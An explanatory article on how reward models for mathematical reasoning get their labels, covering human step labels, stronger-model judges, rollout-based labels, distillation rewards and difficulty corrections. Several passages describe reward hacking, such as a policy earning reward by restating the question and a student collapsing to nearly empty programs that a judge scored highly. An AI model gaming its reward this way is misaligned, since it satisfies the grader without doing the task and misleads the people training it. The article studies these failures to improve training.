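# Using weaker and stronger models to train reward models for reasoning

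## What is a reasoning reward model, and where do its labels come from?

A reasoning reward model is a language model fine-tuned to score another model's work on a problem. Developers use the scores to train that other model, called the policy, or to pick a good attempt from the many it generates. Most research in this area uses mathematics, because a math problem usually has a single final answer that a short program, called an answer checker, can compare with the known correct one. An answer checker works only when the correct answer is already known, and it cannot grade work that has not yet reached an answer.

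A reward based only on the final answer gives little feedback on a long solution. If a policy writes twenty steps and first goes wrong at the thirteenth, the checker returns 0 without showing which step was wrong. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) call such a reward sparse, and they call the problem of finding out which step deserved it credit assignment. The reward is even less informative on hard problems because, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, most attempts contain an error somewhere, so one more verdict of "wrong" adds little. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, gathered 5,700 problems on which their base model failed in all 16 of its tries, and on these a final-answer reward gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. The checker also gives full marks to a solution that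 reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, so the bad steps are rewarded too.

Reward models come in two kinds. An outcome reward model (ORM) reads a complete solution and estimates whether it is correct. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after each step or, more generally, to any prefix, meaning a partial solution up to some point before the final answer. If $r_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$, between 0 and 1, and $y_t$ is the label for that step, training usually minimises

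$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\big].$$

For an ORM, the sum has one term, for the whole solution. Its label is easy to get by sampling a solution and using an answer checker to mark it 1 or 0. An answer checker can't label intermediate steps, so for a PRM most of the difficulty is getting the step labels $y_t$.

There is an indirect way to connect a half-finished solution to the checker, which is to let some model finish it. One sampled continuation from a prefix to a final answer is a rollout, and the share of a model's rollouts that end in the correct answer is its solve rate. With $K$ rollouts $c_1, \dots, c_K$ from a prefix $p$, and a checker $V$ that returns 1 or 0, the estimate is

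$$\hat q(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V(p \oplus c_k),$$

where $p \oplus c_k$ is the prefix with its continuation attached. A model that gets there in six rollouts out of eight has a solve rate of 0.75 from that prefix.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is Best-of-N, in which the policy writes N complete solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. An ORM can do this directly, but a PRM's step scores must first be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest.

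Beam search uses the reward model's scores before a solution is complete. The policy proposes several next steps from each of a small set of prefixes, the reward model scores the extended prefixes, and the search keeps the top few. An inaccurate score can make the search discard a prefix that would have led to a correct answer.

In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward used to update the policy's weights. An ORM gives this reward once, at the end, while a PRM gives one after every step. Wang and colleagues used step rewards to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%. An ORM's reward raised the same model's accuracy to 31.3%. That margin is typical of early results for PRMs with automatic labels, which improved on ORMs by 1–2% according to *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024).

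In all three uses the score is a prediction, and it can be wrong in ways that selection or training will exploit. For this reason, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates programmatic checks from learned evaluators. It also notes that Best-of-N can get worse as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad solution that the evaluator scores highly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that answer checkers had removed the need for a learned judge, which a policy could game, and that PRMs bring one back to score individual steps. It proposes checking each operation in a program against its declared type instead. Written mathematics mostly lacks such declarations, so for ordinary solutions a learned judge is hard to avoid, and the quality of its labels matters a good deal.

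### Is it correct, or does it help?

Take the pair of equations

$$4x + 3y = 25, \qquad 7x + 6y = 49,$$

whose solution is $x = 1$, $y = 7$. A policy might open in any of these ways:

- Helpful: "Double the first equation and subtract the second." This gives $8x + 6y - 7x - 6y = 50 - 49$, so $x = 1$.
- Idle: "We need values of $x$ and $y$ that satisfy both equations."
- Wrong: "Combining the equations gives $10x + 9y = 25$." At the true solution the left side is 73.

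A judge who asks only whether each step is correct fails a wrong step but passes any correct one, even if it makes no progress, such as a restatement of the question. A judge who asks whether the step helps gives that restatement no credit, because it leaves the solver where it started, and rates a helpful step far higher. A wrong step probably sets the solver back, though a capable solver may notice the mistake and recover. If a policy is rewarded for every correct step, it can easily earn more reward by restating the question repeatedly. Setlur and colleagues also use a policy that restates the question to illustrate a step that makes no progress.

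### Human labels

The most obvious way to get step labels is to ask people for them. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released the best-known collection, PRM800K, in 2023. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. To qualify for the main phase, they had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. In that phase, they stopped labelling each solution at the first bad step. The researchers preferred to show them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

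The instructions already distinguished correct steps from useful ones. A "neutral" step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, while a "positive" step also made progress towards the solution. The idle step above would be neutral. In an early phase, labellers rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly selected positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions built this way often got stuck in what the paper calls "endless sequences of neutral steps". The distinction hardly mattered for scoring, however. When the step scores were multiplied, Best-of-1,860 selection reached 78.2% with neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% with them counted as bad. When the lowest step score was used instead, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%. A likely reason is that Best-of-N compares finished solutions, and a correct finished solution must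 include steps that made progress, which isn't guaranteed in beam search or reinforcement learning.

Later rubrics keep the category. *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, rates a correct step "OK" rather than "GOOD" if it only restates earlier information. But a step can also be rated GOOD if it takes a logical approach that turns out to fail. The rubric grades how sensible a step looks, which is a weaker standard than whether the step makes solving the problem more likely.

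Using the PRM trained on human labels to choose among candidate solutions gave 78.2% accuracy on 500 held-out MATH problems. This beat both an ORM and a majority vote, and the lead grew with the number of candidates. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the PRM scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the vote. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage in final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since step labels did better in their own data only when there were many of them. If they are right, step labels are worth collecting in large quantities and for hard problems, which is where skilled human labour costs most.

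The OpenAI team's large ORM and PRM had trained on different data, so the comparison between them was not fair. A proper comparison using human labellers was too expensive, so the team used their best PRM as the labeller and trained smaller reward models on its labels.

### Four ways for a model to supply the label

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts label sources into human, automated and mixed, and describes a trade-off between fidelity and scale. These categories help with budgeting, but the automated one includes several schemes that fail in quite different ways. It is more useful to sort label sources by what the labelling model does.

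One option is for a stronger model to judge the steps. In the OpenAI experiment, the large PRM labelled data for models built with roughly 200 times less pretraining compute, and a step counted as wrong if the PRM assigned it more than a 20% probability of being bad. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, to label the steps of a system that answers questions by searching documents. Human auditors checked 50 runs and agreed with 84% of its step labels. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.82 for steps that give an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge must decide whether a passage adds anything new and useful. These reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit. Nearly all the steps in a mathematical solution are reasoning, although there the judge has a more definite question to settle,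 which is whether the step is correct.

Learning from a stronger model's verdicts resembles distillation. In the sense Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave the term in 2015, a student model trains to reproduce a teacher's whole probability distribution over possible outputs, rather than just the correct output. If the teacher assigns probability $p(v)$ to each possible next token $v$ and the student assigns $q(v)$, the student minimises $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$. After "$8x + 6y =$" the teacher might put most of its probability on 50 and a little on some plausible mistakes, and the student learns to match all of these probabilities. A step label carries far less information, and a reward model trained on it learns to grade solutions, not to write them as the teacher would. Setlur and colleagues also say that a student that imitates its teacher mostly stays below the teacher's level. That limit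 need not hold when the labelling model only has to tell good steps from bad ones.

A small model can also supply labels by completing solutions instead of judging them. In *Math-Shepherd*, a 7-billion-parameter model, the completer, tries to finish each solution eight times from every step, and the answer checker marks the results. This method labeled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without human annotators.

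A closely related method gives a student model a problem along with a text, which may be a teacher's explanation or a policy's prefix. The student attempts the problem, the checker marks the attempt, and the text is scored by how well the student does. Zhou and colleagues use six small students, each of which makes eight attempts per prefix. They score the prefix by its gain, which is the student's solve rate with the prefix minus its solve rate without it.

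The remaining option is weak-to-strong training. A weak supervisor labels examples with its own predictions, and a more capable model, the strong learner, trains on those labels, including the errors. Researchers study this setup as a stand-in for human oversight of systems more capable than people.

| Source of the label | What the labelling model does | What settles the label |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Reads a step and gives a verdict | The model's verdict |
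| Small completer | Tries to finish from the step | The answer checker |
| Student | Attempts the problem with the text | The answer checker |
| Weak supervisor | Gives its own answer or verdict | The model's verdict |

The completer, the student and the weak supervisor do different jobs, so it is misleading to describe them all as weak models supervising strong ones. For example, a small model might be able to substitute a number into an equation but not to work out why anyone would double one equation and subtract another. If this model is the weak supervisor, it may well label the helpful step in the example a mistake, and a strong learner will then train on that wrong label. As a completer, it only has to continue from $x = 1$. It writes $4 + 3y = 25$ and gets $y = 7$, which the checker marks correct, so the step gets credit even though the model could not have explained why the step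 was helpful.

Labelling steps by attempting to finish the solution from them also produces errors. A model too weak to substitute will fail as often after the good step as after the bad one, so both will look worthless. A lucky guess after the wrong step gives that step credit, and with eight rollouts, one such guess raises the solve rate by 0.125. The method also requires a checker. Zhou and colleagues restrict their experiments to mathematics for that reason, and say that subjects with ambiguous or human-judged outcomes would need other outcome signals or a learned verifier. Using a learned verifier would make the labels depend on a model's judgement again.

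## What can a stronger teacher give a reward model?

A stronger model can score a whole solution, mark each step right or wrong, or score every token that the policy writes. More detailed judgements give the policy more feedback per solution, but the policy also learns more of the teacher's tendencies, some of which have little to do with reaching the right answer.

### Marks on steps

According to *SCAN* (2025), a paper about noisy step labels, training a small PRM on a large model's verdicts on individual steps amounts to distilling the large model's ability to detect errors.

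*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared such marks with other labels. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group, labelled the same 860,000 model-written solutions in two ways. In the first, a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each solution and judged every step. In the second, Qwen's mathematics models completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any of these completions, or rollouts, reached the right answer. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels, and two more PRMs on existing datasets, *Math-Shepherd*, which has rollout labels, and PRM800K, which has human labels.

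They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that approves everything scores badly. They also used each PRM for Best-of-8 selection.

| Labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
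| Rollouts, Qwen models | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-72B | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the fewest solutions to learn from, and the PRM trained on the judge's labels came second. The order of the last three rows reverses on Best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that many solutions reach the right answer through a bad step, and a PRM that gives those solutions lower scores loses accuracy when only the answer counts. ProcessBench is the more informative test here because the Best-of-8 scores span only 1.6 points and all fall below plain majority voting, which scores 66.2%.

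The two PRMs also made different kinds of mistake, which the averages don't show. On olympiad problems, the PRM trained on the judge's marks accepted 97.1% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 24.7% of the flawed ones. The PRM trained on rollouts located the error in 12.7% of the flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of the sound ones, probably because the completer often fails on a hard problem even after a correct step. On grade-school problems, where completers rarely fail, rollout labels scored 74.0 and the judge's labels 60.9.

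Consensus filtering relies on the fact that labels from sources that make different kinds of errors are more trustworthy when they agree. The team kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts put the error at the same step. Suppose a solution to the equations in the previous section contains the wrong step "$10x + 9y = 25$", and a completer recovers from it by luck. The rollouts then show no error at that step, the judge marks one, and the filter drops the solution. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A PRM trained on them clearly beat the one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. The discarded solutions probably include many of the hard cases, since a judge and a completer are most likely to disagree on those.

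For their final PRM, the team applied the filter to a larger pool, with six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems. This PRM has 7 billion parameters and scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped label its training data scores only 61.2 when prompted to do the same task. Training on the judge's labels alone gave a score of just 46.5, as the table shows. The final PRM may have surpassed the judge because rollouts use the known answers, which the judge was not given. The larger pool and the PRM's starting point, a model specialised in mathematics, could also explain part of the gain. The final PRM still located the wrong step only 53.9% of the time in solutions that reached the right answer despite an error.

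### A number for a whole solution

A teacher's judgment can also become a graded score. In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distrust a teacher's grading of its own answers, so they infer its judgment from the answers themselves. The teacher, a Llama 3 model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, answers each of a set of questions with no known answers many times, with little randomness. If more than 70% of the attempts give the same answer, the researchers treat that answer as correct. Otherwise, they leave the question unlabeled. The student, with 1 or 3 billion parameters, first trains on the teacher's solutions that reach the majority answer. It then writes 30 solutions to each question.

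The reward model starts from the student's weights and learns two rankings. If $a_T^+$ is a teacher's solution with the majority answer, $a_S^+$ a student's solution with that answer and $a_S^-$ a student's solution with a different one, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(a_T^+)-R(a_S^+)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(R(a_S^+)-R(a_S^-)\big),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A further term trains $R$ to classify each solution as right or wrong, like an ordinary ORM. The student then trains by reinforcement learning on $R$, with a safeguard: a solution whose answer differs from the teacher's majority answer can't earn a positive reward.

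With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the larger student scored 83.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 79.8% after imitating the teacher's solutions and 81.0% for the teacher. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the reward raised the student's score from 31.8% to 40.0%, about the same as the teacher's 39.9%. With the 70-billion-parameter teacher, students gained 1.9 to 4.3 points over imitation but still scored far below the teacher.

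The first of the two rankings is questionable. It places the teacher's solution above the student's even when both reach the same answer, on the grounds that a student more often gets there by bad reasoning. That may be true on average, but the procedure doesn't check whether it is true of a given pair. The reward model can satisfy the ranking just by learning to recognize the teacher's writing, and the accuracy figures suggest that it partly does. For the smaller teacher and larger student on GSM8K, it ranked the teacher's solution above an equally correct one by the student in 93.8% of pairs, but ranked a student's correct solution above a wrong one in only 68.2%. Accuracy was also higher on the first kind of pair in seven of the eight combinations of teacher, student and benchmark.

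Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, do without a trained reward model and use a judge's reply directly. The student writes a short Python program to solve a word problem. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-8B, reads the problem and the program, and the prompt tells it to answer only Yes or No to the question of whether the program is correct. The reward comes from the probabilities of those two words as the next token:

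$$s=\sigma\big(\log p(\text{Yes})-\log p(\text{No})\big)=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}.$$

If the judge gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and No 0.2, the reward is 0.75. Any reward below 0.35 becomes zero. The judge doesn't have to write out its reasoning, so scoring takes little enough compute to be done for every program the student writes.

Before training, the team gave the judge one right and one wrong program for each of 200 problems. It scored the right one higher 88.0% of the time on GSM8K. Ranking the programs by the probability the judge assigned to their text picked the right one 81.5% of the time. With a different judge, Gemma3-12B, accuracy was 85.0% using scores and 49.5% using text probabilities, which is no better than chance. So a model's scores can be much more accurate than its text probabilities for judging solutions.

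The main student had 125 million parameters and solved 21.8% of GSM8K before reinforcement learning. Rewards from an answer checker on about 7,400 labelled problems raised this to 30.5%. The judge's rewards alone, on about 385,000 problems without answers, raised it to 33.1%, so rough rewards on many problems helped more than exact rewards on far fewer. When the team gave the checker the answers to the large set as well, the student reached 36.0%. Adding a second judge trained on GSM8K raised the score to about 40%. The best result, 41.7%, came without the second judge, from combining checked answers on the labelled problems with Qwen3-8B's rewards on about 9,200 problems from GSM-Plus, a harder set of variations on GSM8K.

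The judge's scores can also be unrelated to correctness. A 350-million-parameter student trained only on the judge's rewards collapsed. In the failed runs, the student submitted nearly empty programs, and the judge scored one of these well above a sensible program that gave a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues tried giving zero to any program shorter than four lines, but this sometimes left the student with no reward at all, and it lowered accuracy in runs that had been healthy. Adding checked answers to the mix worked more reliably.

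### A reward for every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and the teacher assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. The student therefore gets feedback on its own text, including how to continue after its own mistakes, whereas ordinary distillation often trains it on text the teacher wrote. According to *Weaken to Strengthen* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026), the developers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 have both used the technique.

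Training minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution $p_S$ is from the teacher's $p_T$. "Reverse" means that the average runs over what the student writes. For a solution $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\big[\log p_S(y)-\log p_T(y)\big].$$

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Let $h_t$ be the problem and all the tokens before position $t$. Then

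$$-\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\Big],\qquad r_t=\log p_T(y_t\mid h_t)-\log p_S(y_t\mid h_t).$$

The right-hand side is the expected total reward of a policy that receives $r_t$ after each token, which is what reinforcement learning maximises. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same problem as maximising this reward.

The reward $r_t$ contains the student's own probability, so it changes as the student learns. This adds a term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p_S(y)]$ to the gradient. The term is zero because it equals $\sum_y\nabla p_S(y)$, the gradient of a sum that is always 1. Training can therefore treat each reward as a fixed number.

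The student might subtract the earlier equations correctly, leaving $50-49$ on the right side, and then write "x", "=" and "2".

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |

Unlike an answer checker's single 0, these rewards pick out the faulty token at once. Had the student written "1", to which it gave a probability of 0.55 and the teacher 0.97, the third reward would have been +0.57. If the remaining 0.05 of the student's probability lies on tokens to which the teacher gives 0.01, the average reward at this position is

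$$0.55(0.57)+0.40(-3.00)+0.05(-1.61)\approx-0.97.$$

The reverse KL divergence there is thus 0.97. The average reward is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A teacher can also give a low probability to a valid step. Suppose the student opens by solving the first equation for $y$, which is a valid method, but the teacher nearly always opens by doubling that equation. If the first distinctive token has a probability of 0.5 for the student and 0.05 for the teacher, its reward is −2.3, close to the penalty for the arithmetic error. Many implementations make this worse by crediting each token only with its own $r_t$. The derivation above also credits a token with all the rewards that follow it, so these implementations ignore the token's effect on later rewards.

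### Does the teacher's step help the student?

He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, tested whether a teacher's preferences improve the student's chances. Their measure, expected reasoning-step return, uses the student's value at a prefix $h$, meaning the probability $V(h)$ that the student reaches the correct answer from there. If the prefix before step $k$ is $h_{k-1}$, the student's own step $s_k$ and a teacher's replacement $s_k^T$ have the advantages

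$$A_k=V(h_{k-1},s_k)-V(h_{k-1}),\qquad A_k^{TR}=V(h_{k-1},s_k^T)-V(h_{k-1}).$$

In both cases the student writes the rest of the solution. The teacher's step therefore gets credit only if the student can use it.

The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the main teacher was a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. He and Li chose 1,200 mathematics problems, 200 for each possible number of successes in the student's five attempts. They sampled 30,000 steps from the 6,000 solutions, and the teacher wrote one alternative to each step. The student then continued 128 times from the prefix alone, 128 times after its own step and 128 times after the teacher's, for a total of 11.52 million rollouts.

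| Student's original attempt | Step kept | Average advantage | Steps that helped | Steps that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Student's | +0.032 | 51.6% | 32.6% |
| Succeeded | Teacher's | +0.007 | 44.8% | 41.2% |
| Failed | Student's | −0.021 | 30.2% | 43.0% |
| Failed | Teacher's | +0.064 | 49.8% | 26.0% |

In solutions that had gone well, replacing a step with the teacher's had almost no effect on average, and it hurt nearly as often as it helped. In failed solutions, the teacher's step raised the solve rate by 6.4 percentage points. A second, weaker teacher also helped more in failed solutions, but the difference was smaller, with gains of 2.2 points in failed solutions and 1.5 in those that had gone well. With 128 rollouts per prefix, the standard error for a single step can be as large as 6 points, so the shares of steps that helped or hurt are rough estimates. The averages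 are much more precise because they cover thousands of steps.

He and Li conclude that the student's steps are more valuable than the teacher's in successful solutions and less valuable in failed ones. Part of that contrast comes from sorting the solutions by outcome. The value of a prefix is the average of the values after every step the student might take next, so the student's steps have an average advantage of zero by definition. Looking only at successful solutions favors steps that happened to turn out well, and looking only at failed ones favors steps that turned out badly. The teacher wrote each replacement step afresh, without any such selection, so it is fairer to compare the teacher's rows with zero. That comparison shows that the teacher helps when the student is in trouble and otherwise makes little difference.

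In the same study, the teacher's average probability for a step's tokens had a correlation of −0.104 with the step's advantage within successful solutions and +0.089 within failed ones. For the gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities, which is the reward in on-policy distillation, the correlations were −0.092 and +0.109. All four are close to zero, so both measures carry very little information about whether a step helped the student.

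He and Li got better results with a simpler signal: how much each step raised the student's probability of the correct answer. They measured this probability by appending the correct answer to the solution so far. The signal's correlation with the advantage was 0.246 in successful solutions and 0.211 in failed ones. When they used the teacher's probability instead, the correlations fell to 0.178 and 0.131. The signal requires a known answer and is still only a weak guide.

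The pair trained a student using the answer checker on solutions that succeed and the teacher's token rewards on solutions that fail. It averaged 59.4% on eight benchmarks, compared with 54.0% for on-policy distillation alone and 50.5% for a standard reinforcement learning method with checked answers. A 4-billion-parameter student reached 73.1%, slightly above its teacher's 72.5%, but only 67.6% with distillation alone. A student can apparently surpass its teacher if checked answers supply part of the reward.

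### When no stronger teacher exists

The developer of the most capable model in a field has no stronger model to use as a teacher. It can still use its own model as a judge, but an identical copy would assign the same token probabilities as the student, so every $r_t$ would be zero. The developer could instead show the copy a reference solution and use its better-informed predictions as the teacher. However, reference solutions are expensive to obtain for the problems that the strongest models still fail.

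Wu and colleagues go the other way and damage the model. They make a copy and either quantise it, which rounds its weights to a few coarse levels, or prune it, which sets small weights to zero. The original plays the stronger model and the copy the weaker one. If their probabilities for token $a$ after context $s$ are $\pi_0(a\mid s)$ and $\pi_w(a\mid s)$, the training target is

$$q(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)}{\pi_w(a\mid s)}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

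with $\alpha=2$ in the experiments. The target raises the tokens that lost most probability through the damage. If the original gives three tokens 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and the damaged copy gives them 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, the target is about 0.69, 0.24 and 0.07. A student that starts as the undamaged model then trains towards this target on solutions that the original wrote in advance. The procedure uses no answer checker, reference solution or outside model, and it trains the policy directly without producing a reward model.

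Across five models and five mathematics and coding benchmarks, contrasting the original model with a quantised copy raised average accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, and contrasting it with a pruned copy raised it by 5.5. Qwen3.5-4B gained the most, rising from 57.7% to 70.5% on a set of competition problems with the pruned copy. Accuracy stayed about the same in two controls, one that rewarded the original's own probabilities and one that contrasted the original with a copy whose predictions were only more random. This suggests that the method does more than make a model more confident in outputs it already rates as likely.

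The gains depend heavily on how the copy is damaged. For Qwen3.5-4B on the same competition problems, rounding the copy to 3 bits per weight gave 68.3% accuracy. Rounding to 8 bits gave 56.0%, probably because the copy was too similar to the original for a useful contrast. Rounding to 2 bits gave 49.9%, well below the untrained model. The rounding method also matters. On another model, simple 3-bit rounding raised accuracy on a competition set from 73.4% to 75.4%, while GPTQ, a different 3-bit method, lowered it to 72.0%. The training signal uses no correct answers, so the team could tell which copies were bad guides only by testing the trained students on problems with known answers.

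## How does a small model label steps by trying to finish the solution?

When a stronger model labels steps, the labels depend on its ability to spot mistakes. The rollout labels in *Math-Shepherd* require only a model to finish the solution from each step and a way to check the final answer. Wang and colleagues took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to rate a position by playing on from it many times. *Math-Shepherd* similarly rates a reasoning step by its "potential to deduce the correct answer".

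The procedure has four parts:

1. A policy writes solutions to problems with known answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of several models and removed duplicates.
2. A program cuts each solution after every step, which gives one prefix per step.
3. The completer writes $k$ rollouts from each prefix, and an answer checker marks them.
4. The share of correct rollouts, $\hat q$, becomes the label for the last step of the prefix. A soft label is $\hat q$ itself. A hard label is 1 if any rollout was correct and 0 if none was.

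Suppose a policy makes an arithmetic error in the third step of its solution to $4x+3y=25$ and $7x+6y=49$, and the completer tries to finish the solution eight times from each prefix.

| Step | Correct rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doubling the first equation gives $8x+6y=50$. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2. Subtracting the second gives $x=1$. | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. So $4+3y=25$, and $3y=29$. | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
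| 4. So $y=29/3$. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The third step is wrong, since $3y$ should be 21, but the completer corrected the error in two rollouts. The hard label therefore marks the step as correct and places the error one step too late. Both kinds of label measure the completer's chance of success from a prefix, which is only indirect evidence that the step is correct.

Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels, mainly because a language model can learn them as two ordinary tokens. Soft labels produced a PRM of about the same quality. To check the labels, the team marked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels agreed with the human marks. A 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85%, and a rule that compared each step with reference solutions reached 75%.

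These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Completers rarely fail on grade-school problems, and the completer did markedly worse when the team removed the test questions from its training data. A developer can train the completer on the problems before using it to label solutions to them, but this doesn't work for problems too hard for the completer to learn.

### Two ways to get a label wrong

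Labels can be wrong because a weak completer may fail after a correct step, and a capable one may recover from a wrong step. Hard labels are prone to both errors because a single successful rollout is enough to mark a step correct. If the completer solves the problem from a given prefix with probability $q$, all $k$ independent rollouts fail with probability $(1-q)^k$.

If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time after a correct step in a hard problem, the chance that all eight rollouts fail and the step is labeled "wrong" is $0.9^8\approx 0.43$. If it still reaches the right answer 30% of the time after a wrong step in an easy problem, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds and the step is labeled "correct" is $1-0.7^8\approx 0.94$.

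| Rollouts per step | Correct step gets "wrong" (solve rate 0.1) | Wrong step gets "correct" (repair rate 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 76% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 19% | 99.7% |

Extra rollouts make the labeler less likely to reject a correct step but more likely to pass a wrong one. This fits what Wang and colleagues saw in their 160 steps, where hard labels became less accurate with more than four rollouts because more wrong steps passed. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew.

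Soft labels don't solve the problem in the example, though. On average they give the correct step 0.1 and the wrong step 0.3, so no single cut-off can accept the correct step and reject the wrong one. The labels don't account for how hard each problem is for the completer.

### Correcting for the completer's ability

*SCAN* measured how label errors vary with difficulty. It used the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, in which human annotators have marked the first wrong step. The completers were Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. Each completer tried every problem 16 times from scratch, and the share it got right is its unaided solve rate, which the paper calls self-confidence. The completer then wrote eight rollouts from each step, and the first step with no successful rollouts was taken as the predicted error.

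Placing an error too early under-estimates the solution's correctness, and placing it too late over-estimates it. Under-estimates occurred mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved unaided. The more capable Qwen model's over-estimates were concentrated on problems it usually solved, where it could repair mistakes, while the Llama model's were spread more evenly. Labels were still most reliable on problems with a high unaided solve rate, where a completer that misplaced an error usually placed it only a few steps late.

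*SCAN* first uses these findings to decide where to run rollouts. The completer itself writes 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training problems, and the share it gets right is its unaided solve rate. *SCAN* drops problems with a low solve rate. For the rest, it treats every step of a solution as correct if the final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, it runs rollouts from each step in turn and stops at the first step from which they all fail. Labelling every step of a ten-step solution would otherwise take 80 rollouts.

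The labels also change. If $c$ is the solve rate from a prefix and $SC$ the completer's unaided rate on the problem, the corrected label is

$$\hat y=\min\!\left(\frac{c}{SC},\,1\right).$$

In the earlier example, suppose the completer solves the hard problem 10% of the time unaided and the easy one 90%. Dividing each label by the matching rate raises the correct step's label from 0.1 to 1, because the completer succeeds as often after the step as before it. The wrong step's label only rises from 0.3 to 0.33. This division also makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable, which matters when a dataset mixes them.

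*SCAN* applies this soft label only to the predicted error and the two steps before it, because if the prediction is late, the real mistake is most likely in one of those two steps. Earlier steps keep their hard labels. In the four-step solution above, with an unaided rate of 0.8, the mistake in step 3 would get a label of $0.25/0.8\approx 0.31$ instead of 1.

Because the label is capped at 1, it reflects a step's correctness but not its usefulness. A step that doubles the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer gets the same label as one that restates the question and leaves that chance unchanged.

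The team used the 1.5-billion-parameter model both to write solutions and to complete them, and labelled 101,000 solutions in 174 GPU-hours. The team estimates that this took 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labelling. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on these labels scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the PRM trained on human labels, which scored 56.5. Adding 97,000 solutions labelled by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score to 59.1.

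*SCAN* reports this as an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, which overstates the effect of the correction because 19.9 is the score of the PRM's base model when prompted to find errors, before any training on step labels. A better-controlled experiment added consensus filtering, with QwQ-32B as the judge. With about 100,000 solutions each, a PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels scored 52.5 and one trained on *SCAN*'s labels scored 60.8. The benefit is therefore about eight points, at least when a judge also filters the data.

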